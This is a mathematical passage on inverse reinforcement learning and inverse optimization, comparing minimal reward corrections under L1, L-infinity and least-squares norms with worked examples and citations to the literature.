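Now suppose the agent has ten houses, each with the option of moving to the same cabin. The agent starts in each house with probability 1/10 and never moves out. Raising the reward for staying now takes 1.7 in every house, or 17 in all. Cutting the reward for working by 17/9, about 1.89, makes staying optimal in all ten houses, because working then earns 10/9 per step and moving to the cabin is worth exactly 10. On the dual side, working can take on at most one unit, so the ten houses together can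 give up only 1/0.9 = 1.11 units. Each unit gains 1.7, which again gives a total of 1.89. If the houses give up equal shares, each gives up 0.11, far below its limit of 1. Only the limit on working binds, so every optimal correction changes only the reward for working in the cabin. Two houses are already enough, since 2·1.7 is more than 1.89.

An analyst should be careful about treating this as a finding about cabin work, because nobody has seen the agent work there and its behavior in each house is the same as when there was only one. If the data record an irrelevant detail of a single house, such as the color of its front door, and the analyst makes a separate state for each of ten colors, the correction also moves from the house to the cabin. This happens because the L1 norm with unit weights adds up the changes to every entry in the reward table, and the number of entries depends on how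 the analyst divides the world into states.

### How many rewards stay the same

Counting constraints shows that the L1 problem always has a solution that leaves the rewards of at least n state-action pairs unchanged, where n is the number of states. The argument relies on a vertex, a corner of the feasible region where at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are variables.

The region has corners if it contains no straight line. Suppose it contains one. Moving along the line in either direction violates no constraint, so the two constraints at each pair force t(s,a) and g(s,a) to stay constant. The change h in V then satisfies h(s) = γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·h(s′) for every pair. The largest absolute entry of h is therefore at most γ times itself, so h is zero. Neither V nor t changes along the line, which is a contradiction, so the region has corners. A linear program that has an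 optimal solution and whose region has corners also has an optimal corner.

At that corner at least n + m constraints hold with equality. Each of the m pairs has two constraints, so both must hold with equality for at least n pairs. Then t = g and t = −g at an observed pair, and t = g and t = 0 at an unobserved pair. In both cases t is zero, so the rewards at these pairs stay the same.

The commuter's process has one state and two pairs, and her sparsest correction changes one road and leaves the other unchanged, so the bound cannot be improved in general. In larger processes, the number of pairs that keep their rewards is often much higher than n, because the bound comes from counting only pairs with a residual of exactly zero, and an unobserved pair with a negative residual also keeps its reward. With ten houses there are 11 states and 22 pairs, and 21 of the pairs keep their rewards. A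 state may also have no pair with a zero residual. In the cabin, working has a residual of 17/9 and resting has a negative residual, while all 20 pairs in the houses have a residual of zero.

When several corrections tie for the smallest total change, the claim holds for some of them but not necessarily all. With unit weights, every V from −250 to −200 gives the commuter a total change of 5, but only the two ends of this range change just one road. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, so it returns one of the sparse solutions. An interior-point method tends to stop in the middle of the optimal range and may return a correction split across roads. An analyst should therefore check whether the number of zeros in a computed correction is due to the choice of solver.

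### Weights equal to the observed frequencies

Suppose that the weight of each observed pair is its occupancy d(s,a). A unit of change then costs as much as it moves the return of the observed behavior, so a change to something the agent does every day costs more than a change to something it does once a year. The dual acquires a simple meaning. Add the observed frequencies to the deviation and write x = d + y. Then x satisfies the conservation rule with its starting term, and the limit y ≥ −d makes x at least zero, so x is the occupancy measure of some policy. The upper limits become

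x(s,a) ≤ 2·d(s,a) at observed pairs,

x(s,a) ≤ w(s,a) at all other pairs.

The dual is thus the original Markov decision process with caps on visits. The smallest weighted correction equals the best nominal return within the caps minus the return of the observed behavior, so it never exceeds the regret, which is the same difference without the caps.

Unobserved pairs have zero occupancy, so their weights must be set separately, and they must be positive. If they were zero, lowering the reward of an untried action would add nothing to the weighted size of the correction, and the smallest correction would have size zero for any agent that always takes the same action in a given state. A weight of 1 or more removes the limit on how often another policy can visit the pair, since no frequency exceeds 1. With such weights, the size of the smallest correction equals the regret exactly when some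 nominally optimal policy visits no observed pair more than twice as often as the agent does.

The ten houses meet this condition, because moving out only reduces the visits to observed pairs. Each house has an occupancy of 0.1, so raising the reward for staying by 1.7 in every house gives a weighted change of 10·0.1·1.7 = 1.7. Cutting the reward for working, which has weight 1, still gives 1.89, so the smallest correction moves back from the cabin to the houses. Its weighted size is the same as for a single house, because the occupancies of the ten copies add up to that of the original state.

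Suppose a commuter takes the coast road on 80 percent of mornings and the motorway on 20 percent, again with nominal rewards of −25 and −20. Her regret is 0.8·5 = 4. The smallest weighted correction lowers the motorway's reward by 5 at a weight of 0.2 per unit, for a total of 1. In the capped process she may use the motorway on at most 40 percent of mornings, which gains her the same amount, 0.2·5 = 1. These weights put only a small penalty on lowering the reward of the better action, because she seldom takes it. An analyst who thinks the commuter knows the motorway well and takes the coast road out of habit has reason to prefer other weights.

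### When rewards may only rise, the total is the regret

The cap on observed pairs arises because a correction can lower their rewards. If a correction may only raise rewards, and only those of observed pairs, then the smallest weighted total Σₛₐ d(s,a)·D(s,a) equals the regret for any process and any observed behavior. The proof consists of two short arguments, one for each direction.

No such correction can cost less. Let x be the occupancy measure of a nominally optimal policy. The observed behavior is optimal under r0 + D, so

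Σₛₐ d(s,a)·(r0 + D)(s,a) ≥ Σₛₐ x(s,a)·(r0 + D)(s,a) ≥ Σₛₐ x(s,a)·r0(s,a),

where the second inequality holds because D is never negative. Subtracting the observed nominal return from both ends leaves Σₛₐ d(s,a)·D(s,a) on the left and the regret on the right.

One correction costs exactly that much. Take V to be the optimal value function under the nominal reward. All residuals are then zero or negative, and −g(s,a) is the shortfall of an action, the amount by which it falls short of the best action in its state. Raise the reward of each observed pair by its shortfall and change nothing else. Observed actions are now worth exactly the value of their state and no other action is worth more, so the behavior passes the test. By the conservation rule, the cost is

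Σₛₐ d(s,a)·[V(s) − γ·Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)·V(s′)] − Σₛₐ d(s,a)·r0(s,a) = (1−γ)·Σₛ μ₀(s)·V(s) − Σₛₐ d(s,a)·r0(s,a),

which is the best nominal return minus the observed return.

The total is fixed, but there may be more than one way to distribute it across the rewards. Suppose an agent takes a two-step detour worth 5 less than the best alternative, through a second state that it can reach only by the detour. We can raise the reward of the first step by 5, or that of the second step by 5/0.9 ≈ 5.56. The agent reaches the second step 0.9 times as often as the first, so both corrections have the same frequency-weighted total. The analyst therefore cannot determine from regret alone whether the agent enjoys the beginning of the detour or the end.

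### Corrections as payments

The same mathematics applies when an outside party, such as a website that wants its users to contribute, pays an agent to follow a particular policy. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, consider the case where this party knows the agent's rewards. A linear program finds the nonnegative payments that minimize the expected discounted sum the agent collects while following the policy. Apart from the factor 1−γ, this sum weights each payment by its frequency, as above.

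Zhang and Parkes use payments that depend on the state alone, which can make the required payment larger. In the house example, the agent also receives the payment for being in the house on the step when it moves out. Staying is then worth 10 + 10Δ and moving 27 + Δ, where Δ is the payment, so Δ has to be 17/9 instead of 1.7. Such payments could not change the commuter's choice, because both of her actions start from the same state and a payment there makes both roads more attractive by the same amount. Zhang and Parkes note that payments attached to state-action pairs can induce any policy. Their program also requires the target policy to beat all others by a small margin, which makes the payment larger than the regret.

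They also treat the case in which the interested party does not know the agent's rewards. The party guesses the rewards and offers payments that would work if the guess were right. If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, the guess was wrong, and its behavior adds linear constraints on the true rewards. The process ends after finitely many rounds, either with payments that work or with proof that none within the budget do. One could test an estimated correction in a similar way, since it predicts how large a payment would make the agent indifferent between its usual behavior and the alternative.

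The weights in the L1 norm determine whether it measures the bonuses offered or the bonuses the agent collects on average. Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, study a principal who adds non-negative bonuses to an agent's rewards and has a budget for the plain sum of all bonuses, which is an upward-only L1 norm with unit weights. They call the smallest total bonus that makes a given policy optimal its minimal implementation. In one example, the agent lands in one of N situations with equal probability, and in situation i the action the principal wants gives the agent cᵢ less reward than its best alternative. To induce that action everywhere, the principal must offer a bonus of cᵢ in each situation, for a total of the sum of all the cᵢ. The agent meets only one situation, so its expected bonus is the average of the cᵢ, which equals its regret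 under the original rewards from acting as the principal wants. They limit the total offered and compare the difference between the two amounts to burning money, though they say that their methods also work with a limit on what the agent collects.

In another of their examples, the best path is worth 8 to the agent and the path that the principal induces is worth 7. A bonus of 1 makes the agent indifferent between the two paths, and the agent still earns 8. They use this indifference to build an algorithm for trees, where each state has exactly one predecessor. Under occupancy weights, the regret identity shows that the same holds in every process. After the smallest upward correction, the observed behavior earns exactly what the best policy earned before the correction.

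Finding the smallest bonus that induces one given policy is a linear program. Choosing which policy to induce within a budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The example with N situations contains the knapsack problem, which is the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Minimal reward correction avoids this difficulty because the observed behavior fixes the policy.

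### The inverse shortest path and its recipe

Ahuja and Orlin solve the inverse shortest path problem with unit weights much as in the proof above. They lower the cost of each arc that lies on the observed route but not on the shortest one by its reduced cost, and leave all other arcs unchanged. An arc's reduced cost is the extra cost, compared with the shortest route, of reaching the arc's end node by a route that finishes with that arc and is otherwise optimal.

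Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Inverse Optimization, Part II*, give an example with 12 nodes. The observed route, 1-2-5-8-11-12, costs 130, and the shortest route, 1-2-3-6-9-12, costs 95. The two share only the first arc. The recipe lowers the costs of the other four arcs of the observed route by 10, 10, 0 and 15. The total reduction is 35, which equals the difference in cost between the routes.

Ahuja and Orlin (1998), in *Combinatorial Algorithms for Inverse Network Flow Problems*, prove without linear programming duality that no smaller correction exists. Describe each route by a list of zeros and ones, with a one for every arc on it. Two such lists differ by −1, 0 or 1 in each entry, so changing the arc costs can shift the gap between the routes by at most the sum of the absolute changes. The gap is 35, so closing it takes a total change of at least 35. The recipe attains this bound because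 summing the reduced costs along the observed route adds and subtracts the distance to each intermediate node once, which leaves the cost of the observed route minus the cost of the shortest one, which is 35.

In a Markov decision process the recipe raises the reward of each observed action by its shortfall under the nominally optimal V. The corrected reward always fits, and finding it requires only solving the nominal process. But the shortfalls telescope to the regret only if each is weighted by the occupancy of its action, because the conservation rule then makes the V terms cancel. With unit weights the total change is the plain sum of the shortfalls, which has no fixed relation to the regret. On a route the unit weights are also occupancy weights, because every arc carries exactly one unit of flow.

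By complementary slackness, the recipe gives the smallest total change exactly when some deviation within the limits withdraws the full weight from every observed pair with a positive shortfall and sends the visits only along actions that are optimal under the nominal reward. In the network, switching from the observed route to the shortest one is such a deviation, because it takes one unit off some arcs and puts one unit on others. In a Markov decision process, the withdrawn visits can accumulate at a pair and exceed its limit, for either of two reasons.

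The recipe can fail to give the smallest correction when many states lead to the same place. In the example with ten houses, it would have to withdraw a unit from staying in each house, which would put nine units on working in the cabin, where the limit is one. The recipe changes the rewards by a total of 17, while the smallest correction changes them by 1.89.

The other is that the agent returns to the same pair repeatedly. Suppose an agent chooses once between two permanent jobs, one paying 1 per step and the other nothing, and takes the unpaid one. With γ = 0.9, the paid job is worth 9 at the moment of choice, so the recipe raises the reward of that choice by 9. Raising the unpaid job's pay by 1 per step, or cutting the other job's pay by 1, has the same effect on behavior with a total change of 1, because the agent receives the new pay at every later step. In a smaller process, solved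 in full below, the recipe changes rewards by a total of 6, when 4 is enough.

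## The smallest largest change: corrections under the L-infinity norm

The L1 norm charges for every change, which is why the smallest correction moved from ten houses to one cabin. The L-infinity norm charges only for the largest change. Once one reward has to change by some amount, the others can change by as much for free, so the linear program given earlier needs only one variable for each state and one for the bound θ:

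minimize θ

subject to g(s,a) ≤ θ/w(s,a) at every pair, and g(s,a) ≥ −θ/w(s,a) at observed pairs.

Write e* for the smallest θ that meets all the constraints.

### Gain per unit of change

By the distance formula, e* is the largest ratio of nominal gain to weighted total change, Σₛₐ |y(s,a)|/w(s,a), over all feasible deviations y. Every feasible deviation is a positive multiple of d′ − d for some occupancy measure d′, and rescaling does not affect the ratio, so one can search over alternative policies instead:

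e* = max over d′ ≠ d of [ Σₛₐ r0(s,a)·(d′(s,a) − d(s,a)) ] / [ Σₛₐ |d′(s,a) − d(s,a)|/w(s,a) ],

or zero if no policy earns more than the observed one. With unit weights, the numerator is the extra return of the alternative, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute changes in frequency, which is at most 2. Call a policy that attains the maximum a critical alternative.

The critical alternative need not be the best policy under the nominal reward. Suppose an agent starts in one of two towns with equal probability and stays there for good. Every day it takes a road with reward 0, although another road has reward 5 in the first town and 2 in the second. The best policy switches roads in both towns, which gains 3.5 and changes the frequencies by 2 in total, a ratio of 1.75. Switching only in the first town gains 2.5 and changes them by 1, a ratio of 2.5, which is e*. If the agent started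 in the first town only one time in a thousand, the switch there would gain 0.005 and change the frequencies by 0.002. The ratio would still be 2.5, since e* depends on how bad the worst mistake is and not on how often the agent makes it.

The ten houses also give a different answer than under the L1 norm. For each unit of occupancy that leaves a house, the gain is 1.7 and the frequencies change by 2, however many houses are involved, so e* is 0.85, as it is with a single house. Splitting a state by a detail that has no effect on the process, such as the color of a front door, does not change e*. Repeating the old correction on every copy gives a correction of the same size, and an alternative policy that ignores the detail has the same ratio of gain to change in frequencies.

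### Loops in a network

In network flow problems the critical alternative is a loop. Ahuja and Orlin build a second network from the changes that the observed flow still allows, with a forward arc at the original cost wherever the flow is below capacity and a backward arc at minus that cost wherever the flow is above zero. Any change of flow that respects the supplies and demands is a sum of loops in this second network. With unit weights, a loop's ratio is the saving around it divided by its number of arcs. The ratio of a sum of loops is an average of the single loops' ratios, so at least one loop does as well as the sum. The inverse problem therefore reduces to finding the loop with the lowest mean cost, which Karp's 1978 algorithm does in time proportional to the number of nodes times the number of arcs.

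The commuter's loop, out along the motorway and back along the coast road, saves 5 minutes over two arcs, or 2.5 per arc. In the 12-node network, the observed route is 35 longer than the shortest, and each has four arcs that the other lacks. The loop of these eight arcs saves 35/8, or about 4.4, per arc, so e* is at least 35/8. It would be higher if some partial detour saved more per arc.

In a Markov decision process, a loop cannot describe a deviation because the flow splits and shrinks at every step, but the ratio is still the nominal gain per unit of changed frequency.

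### The critical alternative fixes the changes

Let D be any optimal correction and y = d′ − d for a critical alternative d′. Then

e*·Σ |y|/w = Σ r0·y ≤ −Σ D·y ≤ Σ |D|·|y| ≤ e*·Σ |y|/w,

where all sums run over the state-action pairs. The first step is the definition of a critical alternative. The second holds because no deviation gains anything under r0 + D, and the last because no weighted change exceeds e*. Both ends are the same number, so every inequality is an equality. It follows that at each pair where the two policies differ,

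- D(s,a) = e*/w(s,a) if the critical alternative visits the pair less often than the agent does,
- D(s,a) = −e*/w(s,a) if it visits the pair more often.

With unit weights, each of these rewards changes by exactly e*. Under the L1 norm, a reward changes only where the deviation has reached its limit. In the house and cabin example, the rewards for staying, moving and working all changed by 0.85 because the alternative of moving out differs from the observed behavior at all three.

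The rule can lower the reward of an action the agent always takes. Suppose an agent starts with equal probability in a tent, where staying gives 0 per step, or in a lodge, where staying gives 1. From the tent it can move to the lodge for a reward of 0, and in the lodge it can only stay. The agent never moves, and γ = 0.9. Moving at once would lower the frequency of staying in the tent by 0.5, and raise the frequency of moving by 0.05 and of staying in the lodge by 0.45. This would gain 0.45, and the absolute changes in frequency sum to 1, so e* is at least 0.45. Raising the reward for staying in the tent to 0.45 and lowering the other two rewards by 0.45 is enough, because staying in the tent and moving out are then both worth 4.5.

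The reward of the lodge thus falls to 0.55, although half of the agent's recorded steps take place there. It falls only because a lower value for the lodge helps explain why the agent does not leave the tent. The data contain no sign that the agent dislikes the lodge, since it has only one option there.

### Choosing among the optimal corrections

Where the critical alternative agrees with the observed behavior, the argument does not determine the correction, which must only stay within the bound e* and make the behavior optimal. In the one-shot choice among rewards 0, 5, 4 and 1, the corrections to the last two rewards are therefore not unique. The last reward, for example, may fall by up to 2.5 or rise by up to 1.5.

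A linear programming solver that treats each D(s,a) as a free variable can return any of these corrections, so the analyst needs another rule to choose one. One option is to take V from the solution and compute D with the formula for the smallest entries. In the one-shot choice, this leaves the last option unchanged.

The rule does not help where V itself is not uniquely determined. In the example of the two towns, the first town determines e* = 2.5, but the chosen road in the second needs a relative gain of only 2, so its reward may change by any x between −0.5 and 2.5. At x = −0.5, the formula lowers the chosen road's reward by 0.5 and the better road's by 2.5. The total change is 3 when 2 would have been enough, and a reader would conclude that the agent dislikes both roads.

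A second linear program avoids this by minimizing the total change while keeping every change within the bound:

minimize Σₛₐ w(s,a)·t(s,a)

subject to the constraints of the L1 program and w(s,a)·t(s,a) ≤ e* at every pair.

In the second town it gives a total of 2, by raising the chosen road by any x from 0 to 2 and lowering the other by 2 − x, so the split is still open. An analyst who wants a single answer can hold the changes that are already determined at their values, minimize the largest of the remaining ones, and repeat. Here this gives an even split, with a change of 1 on each road.

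The opposite extreme is a correction that changes every entry by the full bound. Bérczi, Mendoza-Cadena and Varga (2023), in *Newton-type algorithms for inverse optimization I*, study problems whose solutions are sets of items, such as routes or matchings. They prove that, when costs can change without limit, one can always subtract e*/w from the cost of each item in the observed set and add e*/w to the cost of every other item. In the one-shot choice, this raises the chosen option by 2.5 and lowers each of the other three by 2.5, for a total change of 10, compared with 6.5 under the formula of smallest entries.

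The proof works because an alternative set can contain each observed item at most once. A policy, however, can visit an observed pair more often than the agent does. For example, moving from the tent to the lodge leads to more visits to the observed pair of staying in the lodge, so raising the reward for that pair makes moving more attractive. If an analyst raises both observed rewards by e and lowers the reward for moving by e, staying in the tent is worth 10e and moving is worth −e + 9·(1 + e). The agent's behavior becomes optimal only when e reaches 4.5, which is ten times e*.

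### Three bounds

A few quantities that are easier to compute than e* bound it from below and above. These bounds assume that all weights equal one, the process never ends, and every reward can change.

**Half the regret is a lower bound.** Let d′ be the occupancy measure of a nominally optimal policy. The numerator of its ratio is the regret, and the denominator Σ |d′ − d| is at most Σ d′ + Σ d = 2, so e* is at least half the regret.

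**The smallest correction is at most half the largest advantage.** Let the observed behavior follow a deterministic policy π, and let M be the largest nominal advantage A^π(s,a) of any action over π. Raising the reward of every observed pair by M/2 and lowering every other reward by M/2 makes the behavior optimal. To check this, let V = V^π + M/(2(1−γ)). Adding a constant to V lowers every residual by 1−γ times the constant, which is M/2 here. At an observed pair the advantage is zero, so the left-hand side of the test is 0 + M/2 − M/2 = 0. At any other pair it is A^π(s,a) − M/2 − M/2, which is at most zero. Every reward changes by M/2, so e* is at most M/2.

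If the behavior leaves some states unvisited, the bound holds for any guess about what the agent would do there, but its size can depend heavily on the guess. In the cabin, with the reward for working at 3, an agent that would work there has an advantage of 17 from moving, so the bound is 8.5. If the agent would rest there, the cabin has a value of 0 and moving has a negative advantage. The largest advantage is then 3, for working instead of resting, and the bound is 1.5. The tightest bound comes from an agent that works in the cabin just often enough to give it a value of 13. Moving and working then both have an advantage of 1.7, so the bound is 0.85, which is the exact value of e*.

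Two papers on changing an agent's rewards to make it adopt a chosen policy contain bounds of this kind. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, assume that every policy visits every state. They prove that it is enough to compare the chosen policy with those that differ from it in one state. For changes to rewards alone, their theorem implies

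e* ≥ M·(1 − γ + γα)/2,

where α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. It is 1 if the next state does not depend on what the agent does or where it is, and 0 if some two pairs never lead to the same state.

The dual ratio gives a short proof. Suppose the agent takes the better action once and then returns to π. For each unit of visits switched, the frequencies change by at most 2 at that step, 2γ(1−α) at the next, 2γ²(1−α)² at the one after, and so on. These changes sum to at most 2/(1 − γ + γα), and the gain is M. So if α is 1 or γ is 0, the smallest correction is exactly half the largest advantage. If actions have lasting effects, e* can be smaller than M/2 by a factor of up to 1/(1−γ). Without a margin, the upper bound of Rakhsha and colleagues is M rather than M/2, because their construction lowers the rewards of other actions but never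 raises those of the chosen policy.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, start from the nominally optimal values instead. Let Δ be the largest amount by which an action of the chosen policy falls short of the best action under these values. They prove that, without the margin they add, the smallest possible largest change lies between (1−γ)Δ/2 and (1+γ)Δ/2. They raise the long-run value of each chosen action by Δ/2, lower that of every other action by Δ/2, and compute the rewards that produce these values.

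Shifting V by a constant improves the upper bound to Δ/2 for any observed behavior. If we subtract Δ/(2(1−γ)) from the nominally optimal value function in every state, the residual of each pair becomes Δ/2 minus its shortfall. This lies between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 at observed pairs and is at most Δ/2 at all others, so θ = Δ/2 is feasible. The regret is the average shortfall of the observed actions, weighted by their frequencies. Half the average shortfall is therefore a lower bound on e*, half the largest is an upper bound, and the two coincide if the agent errs by the same amount at every step. This happens in a two-state example of Ma and colleagues, where staying put gives a reward of 1, moving to the other state gives 0, and the chosen policy always moves. Every shortfall is 1 and e* is 0.5, while their bounds at γ = 0.9 are 0.05 and 0.95.

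**e\* is at most half the range of the nominal reward**, however long the horizon and however bad the behavior. If all rewards are equal, every policy earns the same, so any behavior is optimal. Setting every reward to the midpoint between the highest and lowest nominal rewards changes none by more than half the range. The argument fails if the process can end, because a constant reward then favors longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

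| Process | Half the regret | e* | Half the largest shortfall | Half the largest advantage | Half the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Two towns | 1.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| House and cabin (works if there) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Two permanent jobs | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tent and lodge | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

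In the jobs example, changes of 0.45 per step can explain a choice that lowers the agent's long-run reward by 9. The third bound also limits what an analyst can conclude from a small e*. If the nominal rewards lie between 0 and 1, no behavior needs a correction larger than 0.5, so a correction of 0.45 is close to the worst case.

### Computing the bound

A general linear programming solver can solve the program directly. One can also find e* by bisection. A larger θ only loosens the constraints, so a feasible value vector exists for every θ from e* upward and for none below it. With unit weights, the search can start from the interval between half the regret and half the range. Testing the midpoint halves the interval, so twenty tests shrink it by a factor of about a million. Each test is a linear program with one variable fewer than the original, so for a Markov decision process, bisection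 is worthwhile only with a faster way to run the test. Faster tests exist for some network problems, and Bérczi and colleagues cite a 2003 method that solves the inverse matching problem by binary search.

Newton-type methods use the ratio itself. They start with some alternative policy that earns more than the observed one, and set θ to its ratio. Then they look for the policy that maximizes

Σₛₐ r0(s,a)·(d′(s,a) − d(s,a)) − θ·Σₛₐ |d′(s,a) − d(s,a)|/w(s,a).

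If the maximum is zero, no alternative has a ratio above θ, and θ = e*. If it is positive, the policy that attains it has a higher ratio, which becomes the next θ. The maximum is a convex, piecewise linear function of θ, and the update is Newton's method for finding where it reaches zero.

For the two towns, the method can start from the nominally optimal policy, which switches roads in both towns and has ratio 1.75. At θ = 1.75, switching is worth 0.5·5 − 1.75·1 = 0.75 in the first town and 0.5·2 − 1.75·1 = −0.75 in the second. The maximizing policy therefore switches only in the first town, and its ratio is 2.5. At θ = 2.5 the maximum is zero, so the method stops.

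The method always ends. When two successive maximizers both have a positive maximum, the first is at least as good as the second at the old θ, and the second is strictly better at the new, higher θ. Only the penalty for changing frequencies depends on θ, so the second policy must change them by less in total. Because the total change falls at every step, a solver that always returns a corner of the feasible region never returns the same corner twice, and there are finitely many corners.

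Bérczi and colleagues turn the same idea into an algorithm for set problems that also works when each cost may change only within given limits. In each round, it applies the uniform correction for the current bound and calls a solver for the original problem to find the best set. It stops if the observed set is as good as this one. Otherwise, it raises the bound just enough for the two sets to tie, as far as the limits on the changes allow. Bérczi and colleagues prove that the number of solver calls is at most proportional to the number of items times the sum of the inverse weights, after rescaling the weights so that each inverse is a whole number. With unit weights, this product is the square of the number of items.

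Neither part of this result extends to Markov decision processes. The count relies on set sizes being whole numbers, but the total change in occupancy can take any value up to 2. The solver for the original problem is not enough either, because the term |d′(s,a) − d(s,a)| at an observed pair is not linear in d′ when the frequency can increase or decrease. Each Newton step is instead a linear program with extra variables for the observed pairs.

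Requiring whole-number costs does not by itself make the set problems harder. Bérczi and colleagues show that if the original costs are whole numbers and the weights are 1, one can round e* up and apply the uniform correction. The difficulty comes when the observed solutions must also be the only optimal ones. In *Algorithms for Inverse Optimization Problems*, Ahmadian, Bhaskar and colleagues consider a network administrator who sets whole-number link lengths so that the shortest paths are exactly the prescribed ones. Some routing protocols store lengths in a few bits and allow none above 63, so the administrator wants the largest length to be as small as possible. For a single origin-destination pair, they solve the problem in polynomial time. For several pairs whose prescribed paths share no nodes, they prove the problem NP-hard and give an algorithm whose largest length exceeds the optimum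 by at most 1.

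## Which rewards change: two examples solved under each norm

The distance formula gives the size of the smallest correction but does not directly identify which rewards it changes. Two problems, solved by hand with least squares as a comparison, show how the answer depends on when a reward arrives and how many routes lead to it. In both problems γ is 0.5, all weights are 1, and the episode ends after a fixed number of steps. There are no rewards after the end, and every course of action lasts equally long, so the time after the end does not affect how they compare. The calculations count discounted visits without the factor 1−γ, which cancels in every ratio of gain to size.

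### Two paths

An agent at a fork chooses between two paths that share no later states. The path it is observed to take gives a reward of 0 at each of three steps, and the other path gives a reward of 2 at each of three steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, the observed path is worth 0 at the fork and the other is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, so the correction has to close a gap of 3.5.

Write u₁, u₂, u₃ for the changes to the rewards of the observed path, in order of time, and v₁, v₂, v₃ for the changes on the other path. The observed behavior is optimal exactly when

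(u₁ − v₁) + ½·(u₂ − v₂) + ¼·(u₃ − v₃) ≥ 3.5.

Under the L1 norm, the smallest correction changes rewards only at the step where each unit of change closes the most of the gap. A unit closes 1 at the first step, ½ at the second and ¼ at the third, so the minimum is a total change of 3.5 at the first step. The analyst can raise the reward of the observed first step by 3.5, lower that of the other first step by 3.5, or split the 3.5 between them. Closing the gap at only the second step would take a change of 7, and at only the third step, 14.

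Under the L-infinity norm, let θ be the most that any reward may change. The left side of the inequality is largest when every observed reward rises by θ and every other reward falls by θ, where it equals 2·(1 + ½ + ¼)·θ = 3.5θ. The smallest θ that satisfies the inequality is therefore 1, and all six rewards must change by that full amount. Every step on either path then has a reward of 1.

Under least squares, the changes are proportional to their coefficients in the inequality, so they have sizes λ, λ/2 and λ/4 on each path. Substituting them gives 2·(1 + ¼ + 1/16)·λ = 3.5, so λ = 4/3 and the changes have sizes 4/3, 2/3 and 1/3.

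| | Nominal | L1, observed step raised | L1, other step lowered | L-infinity | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed path, step 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Observed path, step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Observed path, step 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Other path, step 1 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Other path, step 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Other path, step 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5/3 |
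| Corrected value of either path | | 3.5 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Total change | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 4.67 |
| Largest change | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Root of the sum of squares | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.45 | 2.16 |

The dual deviation confirms all three sizes. The agent has only one alternative, so there is only one feasible deviation up to scale. Moving one visit at the fork changes the visits by −1, −½ and −¼ along the observed path and by +1, +½ and +¼ along the other, and it gains 3.5 under the nominal reward. Dividing this gain by the largest absolute change, 1, gives a bound of 3.5 for L1. Dividing it by the sum of the absolute changes, 3.5, gives 1 for L-infinity. Dividing it by the root of the sum of their squares, √(21/8) or about 1.62, gives about 2.16 for least squares.

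### Why the L1 correction falls on early steps

Without discounting, the gap would be 6, and a unit change to any reward would close it by the same amount. The L1 correction could then fall on one reward or be split among the six in any way that totaled 6, while least squares and L-infinity would both change every reward by 1. The L-infinity answer follows from Ahuja and Orlin's loop calculation, because the loop out along one path and back along the other has six arcs and gains 6. Discounting leaves this answer at 1 because it shrinks the gain at each step and the change in visits there by the same factor. It changes the other two answers, most of all under L1, where even slight discounting makes earlier changes more effective and so moves the entire correction to the fork.

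Ben-Porat and colleagues prove a related result for processes without discounting or randomness. A principal who pays bonuses can induce a policy exactly when the agent's loss from following it is no larger than the budget. On a single route, the principal can pay the whole bonus at any step. With discounting, the bonus only has to cover the discounted loss, but the principal has to pay it at the first step where the routes differ, because the same payment a step later counts for half as much at γ = 0.5.

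The agent makes only one choice, so its behavior gives no reason to change the reward at the first step rather than the third. With frequencies as weights, the weighted change is the same whether we raise the first reward by 3.5, the second by 7 or the third by 14. The two-step detour earlier had the same kind of tie.

The whole correction can also fall on a late reward if the agent collects it many times. Ma and colleagues studied a grid world where an agent walks from a start cell to a goal cell and stays there. The reward is −1 for entering an ordinary cell, −10 for entering a gray cell, and 2 for reaching the goal, so the optimal path goes around the gray cells. They computed the smallest reward change that makes the agent take a shorter path through two gray cells. They also required each chosen action to beat the alternatives by a small margin.

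Under least squares, the changes had a size of 2.64. They raised rewards along the chosen path and lowered them along the old one. The changes were larger near the start, as in the table above, but there was also a large change of 2.139 at the goal. Under L1, only the reward for the action "go up" in the goal cell changed, rising by 3.27. The agent can repeat that action forever, so reaching the goal sooner became worth the penalty of the gray cells.

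This is consistent with the result for the two paths, which are equally long, so a reward after the end would help both equally and close none of the gap. In the grid world, the shorter path reaches the goal earlier, so the two paths differ in their discounted visits to the goal, and the difference adds up over all the later steps. How much a deviation changes the visits to a state-action pair determines where an L1 correction goes, and discounting is only one influence on that change.

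An L1 correction can change more than one reward. In a second grid, with two goals, Ma and colleagues found an L1 correction that changed 12 of 124 rewards. In a task where a simulated vehicle had to steer toward a new destination, the L1 solution changed 10 of 400 recorded rewards.

The L1 correction for the two paths also doesn't determine the value at the fork, since the corrected paths can share any value from 0 to 3.5. If an analyst knows this value and requires the observed path to be worth v, with v between 0 and 3.5, the only smallest L1 correction raises the reward of the observed first step by v and lowers the reward of the other first step by 3.5 − v. *The Restricted Inverse Optimal Value Problem on Shortest Path under l∞ Norm* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem, in which a network provider adjusts link prices so that a route reserved for emergencies costs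 exactly a given amount and every other route costs at least as much.

### A shared temptation

Now an agent begins in one of three starting states with equal probability. From each start, one action leads to that start's own rest state, and another leads to a state h that all three starts share. Both actions give a reward of 0. The rest states also give 0, and h gives 4. The episode ends after the second step. The agent always goes to the rest state.

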